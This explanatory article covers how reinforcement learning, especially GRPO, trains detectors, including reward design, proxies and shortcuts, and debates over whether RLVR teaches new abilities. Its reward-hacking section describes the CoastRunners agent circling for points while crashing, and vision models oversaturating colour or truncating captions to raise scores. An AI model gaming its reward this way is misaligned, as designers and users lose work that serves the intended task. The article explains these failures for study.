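# How reinforcement learning trains a detector, and what the detector ends up detecting

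## What is a detector trained by reinforcement learning?

A detector is a system that takes an input and reports whether, or where, a target is present. The target may be a fake face in a photograph, an invented claim in a text, a pedestrian in a laser scan or an attack in a server log. In reinforcement learning, the detector gives an answer, the answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

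Reinforcement learning covers much more than detection. As Barto explains in *Reinforcement Learning*, an agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action, and one step later receives a numerical reward and a new state. Actions can have consequences many steps later, and working out which action deserves the credit is a large part of the difficulty. A detector usually doesn't have this problem, because it gives one answer to each input and receives one score, and the next input is unrelated. Barto describes learning from separate trials of this kind as the simple case, though training a detector still has difficulties, most of which come from the score.

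### The loop

Suppose a team wants a model that reports whether a photographed face is fake, meaning that an image generator made it. The team has a few thousand photographs, each labeled "real" or "fake". One round of training runs as follows.

1. The model receives a photograph, say one with the label "fake".
2. It produces several answers. If the model currently gives "fake" a probability of 30% for this photograph, about three answers in ten will be "fake".
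3. A small program compares each answer with the label and gives 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch.
4. The training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that "fake" becomes a little more likely for this photograph, and for others that the model processes in a similar way.
5. The next photograph comes up, and the round repeats.

Most of the field's terms describe parts of these steps. The *policy* is the model, viewed as the probabilities it gives to each possible answer to an input, here 30% "fake" and 70% "real". The number in step 3 is the *reward*, and the program or model that checks the answer to produce it is the *verifier*. When the check is automatic, as it is here, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. A reward means little on its own, so step 4 needs a level to compare it with. An answer's *advantage* is how far its reward is above or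 below that level, and training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common current algorithm, sets the comparison level using the other answers to the same input.

Once the detector is in use, a *hit* is a fake face that it reports, a *miss* is a fake face that it doesn't report, and a *false alarm* is a real face that it reports as fake. The detector reports a face when the probability it gives that the face is fake is above the *alarm threshold*, so the numbers of hits, misses and false alarms depend partly on that threshold.

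### Scoring an answer and showing the answer

Supervised learning, the more familiar way to train a detector, shows the model the right answer and directly raises that answer's probability. The lecture notes *Evaluative Feedback Week #2* explain that supervised feedback gives the correct action regardless of what the learner did, while a reward depends wholly on the action taken. A model trained by reinforcement learning can therefore learn only from answers it produces. If the face model never answers "fake", it never receives a reward for that answer. The slide *Contrast with Supervised Learning* adds that the examples in supervised learning come from a fixed distribution, whereas in reinforcement learning the distribution shifts as the policy changes.

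When a detector gives only a yes-or-no verdict, reinforcement learning differs little from supervised learning. If the detector answers "real" and scores 0, the correct answer must be "fake", so the reward carries the same information as the label, and supervised learning uses it more directly. Designers turn to reinforcement learning when the answer is longer or the score is hard to use directly as a training loss.

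Ordinary training cannot use some scores, such as counts and rankings. It works out how a tiny change in each of the model's internal numbers would change the score, so the score must vary smoothly. Counts and rankings change in jumps. If a detector has found four of seven pedestrians, a tiny change in the model will almost always leave the count at four. Reinforcement learning can use these scores because it adjusts the probability of the answer, which does vary smoothly, and uses the score only as a weight on that adjustment.

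Longer answers matter because many current detectors write out some reasoning before the verdict. Supervised training on such answers requires somebody to supply the reasoning for each photograph. A reward requires only the final label, because the model produces its own reasoning and the verifier scores only the verdict. In KDnuggets' *Interview with Rich Sutton, the Father of Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Sutton says that rewards are less informative than correct examples but more plentiful, and that the supervisor's skill does not limit what the system can learn.

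### Two detectors from 2023

Researchers had long used rewards to tune systems that generate text. *Tuning Computer Vision Models With Task Rewards* (Pinto, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2023) applied the same method to several vision tasks, including object detection, in which a model draws boxes round the objects in a photograph. The researchers first trained a model to imitate human annotations. Then, for each photograph, the model produced two sets of boxes, a program scored both, and the difference between the scores determined whether training made the first set more or less likely. The program only had to supply these scores. The imitation stage was still necessary in practice, because a model starting from nothing would so rarely produce a good set of boxes that it would have learned little from the reward.

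The first reward Pinto and colleagues used for detection was the number of annotated objects that the boxes matched, minus 0.3 for each duplicate box. Average recall, roughly the share of objects found, rose from 54.4% to 68.4%. Mean average precision, which also penalizes surplus and badly ranked boxes, fell from 39.2% to 16.8% because the model now produced many poor boxes. The team then refined the reward and added a supervised part that taught the model how much confidence to attach to each box. Mean average precision rose to 54.3%, with average recall at 67.2%.

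In the same year, Luo, Liu and colleagues, in *Reward Finetuning for Faster and More Accurate Unsupervised Object Discovery*, trained a detector without human labels. It looks for things that move, such as cars, cyclists and pedestrians, in lidar, the laser scans that some self-driving cars use to map their surroundings as a cloud of points. In place of labels, they wrote down what makes a box good. It should be about the size of a car, truck, cyclist or pedestrian. The points should lie near its sides, since a laser hits the surface of an object. It should contain points that were absent on other drives past the same spot, and few that are always there. A box that breaks basic rules, for instance by floating too far above the road, scores 0.

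In each round, the detector proposes boxes, a program randomly shifts and resizes them, and the reward ranks the results. The best boxes become the targets for a step of supervised learning, so this is reinforcement learning only in a loose sense. In *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*, Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020) propose viewing all reinforcement learning as supervised learning of this kind.

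Luo and colleagues found the random shifting indispensable, as precision was 41.8% with it and 0.0% without it. With longer training, the full method raised precision on the Lyft driving dataset from 23.9% before the reward stage to 45.3%. The same kind of detector trained on human labels reached 60.4%. The method did use a little human labelling, because it took the typical sizes from the boxes in the Lyft data.

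### Two uses from 2026

Recent detectors often start from a large model that handles both images and text. *ClueAegis* (Cao, Chu and colleagues, 2026) trains one to tell AI-made images from real ones. The model first picks one of twelve kinds of clue to examine, such as shadows, lettering or human anatomy, then reasons about it and gives a verdict. The reward is a weighted sum of three checks: whether the verdict is right, whether the choice of clue matches the annotation, and whether the answer has the required format. The starting model was right 57.82% of the time, averaged over three test collections. Supervised training raised this to 96.40%, and reinforcement learning with GRPO then added about one percentage point, bringing it to 97.54%.

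*HalluScope* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector to mark each hallucination in a model's answer about an image and name the type of error. Hallucinations here are passages that do not fit the image, the question or common knowledge. Detector output in the wrong format gets no reward. Otherwise, the reward depends on how much the marked passages overlap with the labelled ones and whether the error types match. Marking the wrong number of passages lowers the overlap score. For example, marking four when the label has two multiplies that score by about 0.14. On a public benchmark, the larger of the paper's two models scored 64.03 for locating hallucinations, compared with 36.86 for the model it started from. This gain is the combined effect of supervised training and GRPO.

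Both teams used the same algorithm, and nothing in it is specific to images or hallucinations. The labels and the scoring rule determine what the model is trained to detect. If somebody swapped the two labels in the face team's files, every reward of 1 would become 0 and every 0 would become 1, and the same code would train a model to call real faces fake and fake faces real. If the labels were "indoors" and "outdoors" instead, it would train a detector of indoor photographs. The starting model does make some difference, because a model that already detects fakes well would seldom give the answers that the swapped labels reward, and so might learn slowly at first.

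### From the concept to the behaviour

The *intended concept* is what the designers want the detector to find. Training uses it only indirectly. Labels stand in for the concept, the reward stands in for the labels, and the model learns whatever behaviour earned reward on the training inputs. Each stand-in is a *proxy*, a measurable substitute for the intended concept, and a mismatch can arise at each step.

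The labels used to train a detector may not match the concept it is meant to detect. Jin and colleagues took theirs from another AI model, Gemini-3-Pro, which inserted errors into correct answers and marked the errors in incorrect ones. A detector that fits these labels perfectly has learned to find whatever Gemini-3-Pro inserts or marks, which is close to real hallucinations only to the extent that Gemini-3-Pro is reliable. Cao and colleagues' labels for whether an image is synthetic are more reliable than their labels for which clue shows it, because the first are based on how the image was made, while another model produced the second.

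The reward can fail to match the labels. Pinto's two detection rewards used the same annotated photographs but produced very different detectors, because the first reward left out most of what makes a box good. When Luo and colleagues removed the size term from their reward, precision fell from 38.3% to 22.4%, and the boxes came out the wrong size. A verifier can also contain simple mistakes. If the face team's program only searched the answer for the word "fake", "I see nothing fake here" would earn full reward on a fake photograph. That is an *accepted error*, an answer that the verifier rewards although it fails the intended task.

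A detector's behaviour can differ from the intended concept even when every label is right and the verifier has no faults. If all the fake faces in the training set are square images and the real ones are not, a model can earn full reward by checking the shape. A cue like this, which accompanies the target in the training data but is not the target, is called a *shortcut*. Testing on similar photographs will not reveal the shortcut. It is more likely to show up in a test on a *held-out type*, which is a kind of target kept out of training, such as fakes from a different generator.

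### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means gaining reward while performance on the intended task falls, or while the system bypasses the task. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives the classic example, an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but gives no direct reward for progress round it. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where, under the scoring rules as written, it could keep earning points by circling and hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players.

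Pinto and colleagues saw milder cases in the other vision tasks they tried alongside detection. They trained a model to colour black-and-white photographs and rewarded it for saturated colour. It soon produced extremely saturated pictures, so they had to cap that part of the reward. A captioning model began to end sentences unfinished on "with a", because the extra words could slightly raise the automatic score.

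It is less clear whether their first object detector belongs on this list. Its reward rose and its precision collapsed, which looks like reward hacking if the designers wanted accurate boxes. But the detector may have done what the reward was for if it was meant for someone searching an archive who would rather discard ten bad boxes than miss one object. The answer depends on the intended task, which the training curves don't show.

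## How does a reward change the detector?

A reward affects the detector only by changing the model's internal numbers, and the *policy gradient* is the calculation that turns rewards into those changes. For each internal number, the gradient gives the direction and relative size of the small change that would raise the average reward fastest. Ronald Williams published the basic version in 1992 under the name REINFORCE, and GRPO builds on it.

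### From a score to an adjustment

Take one photograph. The model gives each possible answer y with probability π(y), and the verifier pays that answer a reward R(y). The *expected reward* J is the average over many attempts, so it adds up probability times reward over all possible answers:

J = Σ π(y) R(y)

Training changes the probabilities and leaves the rewards alone. If ∇ stands for the slope with respect to the model's internal numbers, the slope of the expected reward is

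∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π(y)

Nobody can compute this sum directly for a detector that writes out its reasoning, because it runs over every text the model could produce. A standard identity gets round the problem. The slope of a logarithm is the slope of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so ∇ log π(y) = ∇π(y) / π(y), and therefore ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇ log π(y). Putting this into the sum gives

∇J = Σ π(y) R(y) ∇ log π(y)

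Every term now contains π(y), so the sum is an average over the answers the model gives. The trainer can estimate it by sampling a few answers and averaging the reward times ∇ log π(y). The factor ∇ log π(y) is the direction that makes answer y more likely, and the reward sets how far to move in that direction. The formula doesn't use the slope of the reward, so counts and rankings can serve as rewards.

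An estimate from a few answers is noisy. If the verifier paid 11 for a right answer and 10 for a wrong one, every sampled answer would get a strong push upwards, and the useful difference between them would show only after a great many samples. The remedy is to subtract a comparison level b, the *baseline*, from each reward. This doesn't change the average, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and the slope of a constant is zero:

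Σ π(y) b ∇ log π(y) = b Σ ∇π(y) = b ∇1 = 0

The argument needs b to be the same whichever answer the model gives. What remains after the subtraction, R(y) − b, is the advantage.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, writes the gradients for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in the same form, as a coefficient times ∇ log π(y). In supervised fine-tuning, people select the answers and the coefficient is always 1, whereas in reinforcement learning the model generates the answers and the coefficient depends on the reward.

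### A detector with one adjustable number

A face detector with one adjustable number, θ, shows the effect of this difference. Suppose the photograph is fake and the detector gives the right answer with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^−θ). The slope of p with respect to θ is then p(1 − p). If the right answer earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one 0, the expected reward is p, so the reward gradient is also p(1 − p). Supervised learning reduces the *log-loss*, −log p, which means it raises log p. The gradient of log p is p(1 − p) / p, or 1 − p.

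The extra factor p is the fraction of attempts in which the model produces the right answer. Each right answer pushes θ up by 1 − p under either method, but supervised learning supplies it every time, while reward training depends on the model producing it. At p = 0.01 the reward gradient is 0.0099 and the log-loss gradient is 0.99, so a confidently wrong detector learns a hundred times more slowly from the reward.

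Larger steps don't solve this, because they multiply the update from every photograph by the same factor. Under the reward, a photograph at p = 0.5 has a gradient of 0.25, about 25 times that of the one at p = 0.01. Under log-loss, its gradient is 0.5, about half that of the one at p = 0.01. Reward training therefore concentrates on photographs that the detector gets right about half the time, while log-loss training concentrates on those it gets right least often.

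Subtracting a baseline from the reward can make the same detector's updates less noisy. At p = 0.3 without a baseline, a right answer moves θ by 0.7 and a wrong one doesn't move it. With the average reward, 0.3, as the baseline, a right answer moves θ by 0.49 and a wrong one by 0.09, both towards "fake". The average update is 0.21 either way, but the standard deviation is 43% lower with the baseline. Once the detector is right more than two-thirds of the time, though, using the average reward as the baseline makes its updates noisier than using none.

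*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a way to raise log p using only rewards. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the method's gradient as the ordinary one multiplied by 1/p, which turns p(1 − p) back into 1 − p for the one-number detector. The method also did better than GRPO in a maze task with graded rewards, though its developers treat this result as preliminary. It still needs at least one right answer among the samples, because the factor 1/p can't amplify a success that never occurred.

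### GRPO, step by step

GRPO's predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), takes its baseline from a second model that learns to predict the reward and is often as large as the model being trained. GRPO instead uses the average reward of several answers to the same input. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this saves the memory needed for one full set of model weights, leaving only the current model and a reference copy in memory.

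For each photograph, the trainer samples a group of answers and the verifier scores them. Suppose the photograph is fake and two answers out of eight are right. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 0.433. GRPO subtracts the mean from each reward and divides by the standard deviation:

- right answer: (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73
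- wrong answer: (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58

The two positive advantages add up to 3.46 and the six negative ones to −3.46, so they cancel out. (Some programs use the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight, and get advantages of +1.62 and −0.54.) When the verifier scores only the whole answer, every *token* (a word or piece of a word) in it receives the same advantage. The training then makes all the tokens of the right answers more likely, including any poor reasoning that came before a right verdict.

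Generating answers takes a lot of computation, so trainers often make several adjustments from one batch. After the first adjustment, the model differs slightly from the one that wrote the answers. GRPO therefore multiplies each token's advantage by a ratio, the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. It also stops rewarding changes that move this ratio beyond a set range, which is called *clipping*. With a typical range of 0.8 to 1.2, a token that started at probability 0.30 gets no further upward push in a right answer once it reaches 0.36, and no further downward push in a wrong answer once it falls to 0.24. Clipping limits the effect of one batch, and the next batch starts again from the new probabilities.

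A separate penalty limits drift over the whole run. For each token it computes

q/π − log(q/π) − 1

where π is the token's current probability and q is its probability under a reference model, usually the one that training started from. The result is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. If q is 0.3, the penalty is 0.19 when π has risen to 0.6 and 0.43 when it has risen to 0.9. The trainer multiplies it by a small weight and subtracts it from the objective.

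*DeepSeekMath* used a KL penalty weight of 0.04 and sampled 64 answers per question. It updated the model only once per batch, so clipping had no effect. Reinforcement learning raised the MATH benchmark score of a seven-billion-parameter model that had already had supervised training from 46.8% to 51.7%.

### What the division does

Subtracting the mean acts as an ordinary baseline, apart from a constant factor that comes from including each answer in its own average. Dividing by the standard deviation, however, changes what the training maximizes.

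If all the rewards in a group are the same, each one equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero. The detector then learns nothing from them, and programs usually skip the photograph, as *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes. If the detector is right with probability p, a group of G answers is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. At p = 0.01 and G = 8, that is 92% of groups. Almost all of these are unanimously wrong, so the detector usually learns nothing from the photographs it most needs to learn from, even though the file contains their correct labels.

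Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, estimated how often a group gives no signal on a real collection of tasks. They used 215,608 mathematics problems with existing records of how often a language model succeeded in 64 attempts. With groups of eight, 44% of the problems would give no signal. Groups of 64 would reduce this to 17%, but the model had solved 11.2% of the problems either in all 64 attempts or in none, and for those a larger group makes no difference. A variant called DAPO discards unanimous groups and samples replacements. This avoids wasted updates, but it can't produce a right answer that the model never gives.

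When a group contains only two different rewards, their sizes don't affect the advantages. Suppose a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets −c. With two right answers in eight, a right answer's reward is 0.75 × (1 + c) above the mean and the standard deviation is 0.433 × (1 + c), so (1 + c) cancels when one is divided by the other. The advantages are +1.73 and −0.58 whether c is 0, 1 or 100. Given a photograph of a real face, a yes-or-no detector can only answer correctly or raise a false alarm, so making the penalty for false alarms ten times as large changes nothing. Consistent with this, a larger penalty had little effect in one experiment on security alerts.

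The size of the penalty for a wrong answer matters again when there is a third reward. Suppose the detector can also answer "unsure" for a reward of 0, and a group has two right answers, two unsure and four wrong. If a wrong answer gets a reward of -1, "unsure" gets an advantage of +0.30. If a wrong answer gets -10, "unsure" gets +0.90, almost as much as the +1.09 for a right answer.

The division also amplifies rare successes, and it amplifies a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer. If k answers out of G are right, each right answer gets an advantage of √((G − k)/k). *SPPO* (2026) derives this formula in terms of the success rate. With one right answer in 16, the right answer gets +3.87 and each wrong one gets −0.26. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that without the division, the advantage of a single right answer would be about a third as large in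 a group of eight, and as little as a tenth in groups of 64 to 128.

A group can give one answer a large advantage and still produce a small update. Bay and Yearick prove that, with right-or-wrong rewards and before any clipping, the update equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards times the difference between the average directions of the right and wrong answers. For the one-number detector, that difference is 1, so a group with one right answer in 16 moves θ by 0.24 and an evenly split group moves it by 0.5. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the same groups would move it by 0.06 and 0.25. The division narrows the relative gap between hard and half-learned photographs, but half-learned ones still get the larger update.

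In very large groups, the average update for this detector is √(p(1 − p)), which is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) describes this function as a rescaling of p, the chance of a right answer. The function rises whenever p rises, so the same detector is ideal under both objectives, but the updates that lead to it differ. The last column below shows roughly how many average updates the one-number detector needs to get from p = 0.01 to p = 0.5 at a step size of 0.1.

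| Training | Quantity it raises | Gradient | At p = 0.01 | At p = 0.5 | Updates from 1% to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reward | p | p(1 − p) | 0.0099 | 0.25 | 1,080 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 2 arcsin √p | √(p(1 − p)) | 0.0995 | 0.50 | 200 |
| Log-loss | log p | 1 − p | 0.99 | 0.50 | 56 |

The middle row doesn't hold at low p because real groups are too small. With eight answers and p = 0.01, all the answers in most groups get the same reward, and the average update is only about 0.026. Bay and Yearick calculate that reaching 95% of the large-group value takes 69 answers for an input with a 5% success rate and 11 for one with a 50% success rate.

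### When the detector reports a probability

Some detectors report a probability instead of a verdict, and for these the division can do harm. Their usual reward is a *proper scoring rule*, which is highest on average when the reported probability is the true one. One example is the negative of the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the reported probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a fake face and 0 for a real one.

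Suppose nine in ten photographs of a certain kind are fake and the detector reports about 90% for them. Raising the report slightly increases the reward at a rate of 0.2 on a fake photograph and reduces it at a rate of 1.8 on a real one. Fakes are nine times as common, so the two effects cancel and the report stays at 90%, where it should be. But the spread of rewards within a group is also about nine times larger on the real photographs, so dividing the rewards by that spread makes the two effects the same size. Fakes are still nine times as common, so the report drifts towards 100%.

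*AlphaBet* (2026) tested the effect of dividing by the standard deviation on a language model that forecasts events. It compared two pairs of training runs, one pair with the Brier score as the reward and the other with a logarithmic score. The runs in each pair differed only in whether they used the division. In both pairs, the division made the reported probabilities progressively worse on both scores, mainly by making them too extreme. The model's top choice was right about as often either way, so a test that measured only accuracy would not have shown that the probabilities had worsened.

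### Wrong answers with a positive advantage

A wrong answer's reward can exceed the group average when rewards are graded, but not when they only mark answers as right or wrong. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a detector of faulty solutions. The detector reads a problem with two proposed solutions, one right and one wrong, and rates its confidence in each as −2, −1, 1 or 2. Its reward is 1 or 0.5, depending on the margin, if it rates the right solution higher, and −1 or −2 otherwise.

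In one example, the detector preferred the wrong solution and received a reward of −1. The average reward for its group of answers was even lower, at −1.125, so this wrong verdict received an advantage of +0.125 and training made it more likely. In one early training batch, 18% of all answers were wrong but still had a positive advantage.

The proposed fix, CoRPO, never lets the baseline fall below a fixed pass mark, here 0, so the wrong verdict in the example gets −1. Once the group average rises above the pass mark, CoRPO works like GRPO. The table gives the average accuracy over 16 attempts per problem.

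| Trained on | Tested on | GRPO | CoRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coding | 67.1% | 65.5% |
| Coding | Mathematics | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Mathematics | Coding | 47.0% | 47.2% |

Garg and colleagues have only thin evidence for their conclusion that CoRPO generalizes better to unfamiliar subjects. The test sets held 157 mathematics problems and 196 coding problems, so the 1.5-point gain on mathematics amounts to only two or three problems, and CoRPO lost about as much on the subject it had trained on. Replacing the 0-to-10 ratings with the four-value scale had a much bigger effect, raising CoRPO's average accuracy on that subject from 37% to 56%.

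Whether this is a flaw in GRPO is also debatable. An answer that scores −1 when the average is −1.125 is better than average by the designers' own grades, and making it more likely raises the expected reward. While the group average stays below the pass mark, CoRPO's baseline is a constant, and subtracting a constant leaves the average gradient unchanged. The fix therefore alters the size and noise of individual updates more than their average direction. Garg and colleagues partly accept this view of baselines, since they cite theoretical work in which a baseline's main function is to control how aggressive updates are. A designer who never wants to reinforce a less bad wrong answer could more directly give all wrong answers the same reward.

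### Disputes over the hard cases

Researchers also disagree about how much weight hard inputs should get. In 2025 Zichen Liu and colleagues criticized the division for giving too much weight to very easy and very hard problems, and proposed Dr. GRPO, which leaves it out. Bay and Yearick found that in very large groups, the division raises the share of the total update that goes to problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with groups of eight, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

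That simulation also gives a reason to keep the division. It trained 6,000 one-number models like the detector above, with starting success rates taken from the mathematics problems. After 150 steps, the quarter with the lowest starting rates averaged 99% success with the division and 88% without it. Part of the gap may come from step length, because dividing by a number that is never above 0.5 at least doubles every update. Each input in these models also has its own adjustable number, so learning one photograph can't worsen performance on another, which can happen in a real detector.

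*Rewards as Labels* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a different criticism, of the ratio by which GRPO multiplies each token's advantage. If a token in a right answer has become less likely since the model wrote it, its upward push shrinks when it should grow. If a token in a wrong answer has become more likely, its downward push grows, and clipping doesn't limit it. In the paper's training runs, tokens in right answers whose ratio had fallen below 0.8 had an average weight of 0.69, and tokens in wrong answers whose ratio had risen above 1.2 had an average weight of 1.36. But these groups made up only 0.22% and 0.34% of tokens, and about 94% of tokens had a weight very close to 1. The ratio also measures recent change, so a very unlikely token can still get its full weight.

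The REAL method treats the reward as a class label. It computes how much more or less likely each answer has become since the model wrote it, then trains this score to be above zero for right answers and below zero for wrong ones. It uses an ordinary classification loss, which limits the weight of any one answer. Because each score is compared with a fixed zero, a group of eight wrong answers still produces an update. For a yes-or-no detector, making "real" less likely makes "fake" more likely, so REAL would provide a training signal when every answer in a group is wrong, whereas GRPO provides none.

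Zhai and colleagues tested REAL only on mathematics. Their smaller model averaged 52.6% over six benchmarks with REAL, compared with 43.1% with GRPO and 45.9% with DAPO. GSPO, an earlier method that also computes its ratios for whole answers, reached 51.9%. The larger model averaged 63.2% with REAL, 61.5% with GSPO and 59.2% with GRPO. GSPO therefore achieved most of REAL's gain over GRPO, and the few badly weighted tokens probably do not account for all of that gain.

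Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, look at answers that begin with the same words. Suppose three of six answers about a photograph share an opening that examines the lettering. One of them earns 1 and the other two earn 0, while the remaining three answers earn 0.5 each. The lettering answers average 0.33, below the group average of 0.42, so training makes their shared opening less likely, although the best answer used it. The opening occurs three times, which triples the effect. Sullivan and Koller's fix, λ-GRPO, divides each token's contribution by the number of answers that share the text up to that point. In the example, this cuts the effect to a third, but training still makes the opening less likely.

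λ-GRPO did better than GRPO in 15 of 20 comparisons, which covered two small models on five mathematics benchmarks, with and without the drift penalty. The clearest gain came from the model based on Qwen, trained without the penalty. Its average score started at 51.8%, then fell to 48.4% with GRPO but rose to 55.8% with λ-GRPO. With the penalty, it averaged 53.9% with GRPO and 57.4% with λ-GRPO. The second model, based on Llama, averaged 10% or less with either method. An opening that usually leads to a wrong verdict probably should become rarer, so the case for the fix depends on how often the model would have learned to correctly finish answers that begin that way.

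## Does the reward teach a new skill or strengthen one the model already has?

Some researchers conclude that RLVR only makes a model's existing good answers more frequent and adds no new abilities, because reinforcement learning can only reward answers the model already produces. Others hold that longer or better-designed training does add abilities. Most of the evidence comes from language models that solve mathematics and programming problems.

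The constraint applies to the current model, which changes with every update, so it may loosen as training proceeds. Suppose a right answer needs two independent steps, and the starting model gets each one right 1% of the time. It will get both right about once in 10,000 attempts, so training will probably never include a success. But if easier inputs need only one of the steps, rewards on those inputs might raise each step to 50%, and the model would then solve the hard input one time in four. Only experiments can show whether training builds up abilities in this way.

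### One attempt against many

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR using pass@k. The model gets k attempts at each problem, and the problem counts as solved if at least one attempt is right. This is ordinary accuracy when k = 1, but a large k shows roughly which problems the model can solve at all.

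The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. In another training run, the success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt but fell with 256 attempts.

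Training can raise a model's success rate in one attempt while lowering it over many attempts, if it improves some problems at the expense of others. Suppose a model solves each of two problems in 10% of attempts, and after training it always solves the first and never the second. The average chance of solving a problem in one attempt rises from 10% to 50%, but the average chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts falls from 99.9% to 50%.

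A model with hundreds of attempts may hit the right number by luck, so the team read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the starting model solved 25 problems at least once but in less than 5% of its attempts. For 24 of them, at least one answer had correct reasoning. These samples are small, but programming problems showed the same pattern, and a program written by lucky guessing will almost never pass all the tests.

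Yue and colleagues found little difference between six reinforcement learning algorithms. Distillation, which is supervised training on reasoning written by a stronger model, raised success at every number of attempts they tested. The small models could therefore learn to solve more problems, but the usual reward training didn't teach them to.

Pass@k is useless for a detector that gives only a yes-or-no verdict, because tossing a coin gives the right verdict at least once in eight attempts 99.6% of the time. A version for detectors would have to check something harder to guess, such as the location of the fault or the reasoning behind the verdict.

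### The case for new abilities

*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews the experiments on both sides. One that suggests reward can teach a new skill is ProRL, which trained a model for much longer than usual, with a drift penalty and periodic resets. Its developers reported solutions that sampling from the starting model did not reach, with the largest gains on tasks where that model did worst. Another group found that GRPO tends to reinforce right answers that are already likely. After they added a bonus for unlikely right answers and trained for longer, the model proved more theorems when given many attempts, an improvement of the kind that Yue and colleagues did not find.

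Pan, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested one kind of reset in *FABSVer*, which makes the current model the new reference for the drift penalty. They prove that the average reward cannot exceed the model's drift from the reference plus a constant, so a model that has stopped drifting has limited room to improve. With three resets, their models' average single-attempt accuracy was 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher than without them. The gain is small, and single-attempt accuracy can also rise when a model only becomes more consistent.

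The two sides disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Yue and colleagues tested common training recipes and leave open whether much longer training could overtake the starting model. They also acknowledge that a model choosing words at random would produce every correct solution if given an astronomical number of attempts. So an ability counts as "already present" if the model shows it within a feasible number of attempts, which in their tests meant up to about one or two thousand. If training makes a one-in-a-million answer common, it has added an ability for most practical purposes.

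### Gains from random and wrong rewards

Other evidence comes from rewards that contain little or no information about the right answer. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics that started at 49.4% on the MATH-500 benchmark. Each run used a different rule for giving a reward of 1. The rest of the training was the same, except that the run that rewarded wrong answers used only problems on which the starting model's most common answer was wrong.

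| Answers that earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| Those that matched the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Those that matched the starting model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Those that matched a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A random half of all answers | 21.4 |
| Those with a final answer in the required format | 13.8 |

The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved under all the non-random rewards, including the one for wrong answers. But Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models mostly stayed flat or got worse under the random and wrong rewards. The OLMo models improved clearly only when the reward reflected the correct answer. Even Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained little from the uninformative rewards on the AIME 2025 competition, whose questions were newer than the model.

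Much of the gain came from a habit Qwen2.5-Math-7B had before training. At that point, 65% of its answers included Python code, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. Shao and colleagues then made the original model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python." This raised its score by 15.0 points but lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's by 21.6.

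Code use does not explain all of the improvement. When Shao and colleagues withheld rewards from answers containing Python, the format reward stopped helping, but the wrong-answer reward worked as well as before on MATH-500. They suggest that many of the wrong answers were close to the right ones, so the reward still favoured mostly sound reasoning. With correct rewards, the model's use of code first rose and then fell as it got better at reasoning in words, which they take as a sign of real learning.

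The size of the gains depends on the starting score, which critics dispute. Graphcore's *Spurious Rewards*, a short review of the paper, gives the critics' figure for the untrained model as 64.3%. From that baseline, the random reward's gain shrinks from 21.4 points to 6.5, and the correct reward's from 29.1 to 14.2. The model is also very sensitive to the prompt. In a follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the team reports that an irrelevant prompt improved the model's score by 19.4% over the default one. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat good prompting, which requires no training, before anyone credits it with better reasoning.

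### Why random rewards can help

Random rewards have an average advantage of zero, so their updates to the model should cancel out. Shao and colleagues trace the gains to GRPO's clipping, which limits how far one batch can change a token's probability. The usual limits are 0.8 and 1.2 times the previous probability. For a token at 0.9, clipping stops a fall at 0.72 but would stop a rise only at 1.08, which no probability can reach. Random rewards can therefore gradually favour whatever the model already tends to write, such as Python. When the team turned clipping off, the steady gain disappeared, though individual runs still rose or fell by chance.

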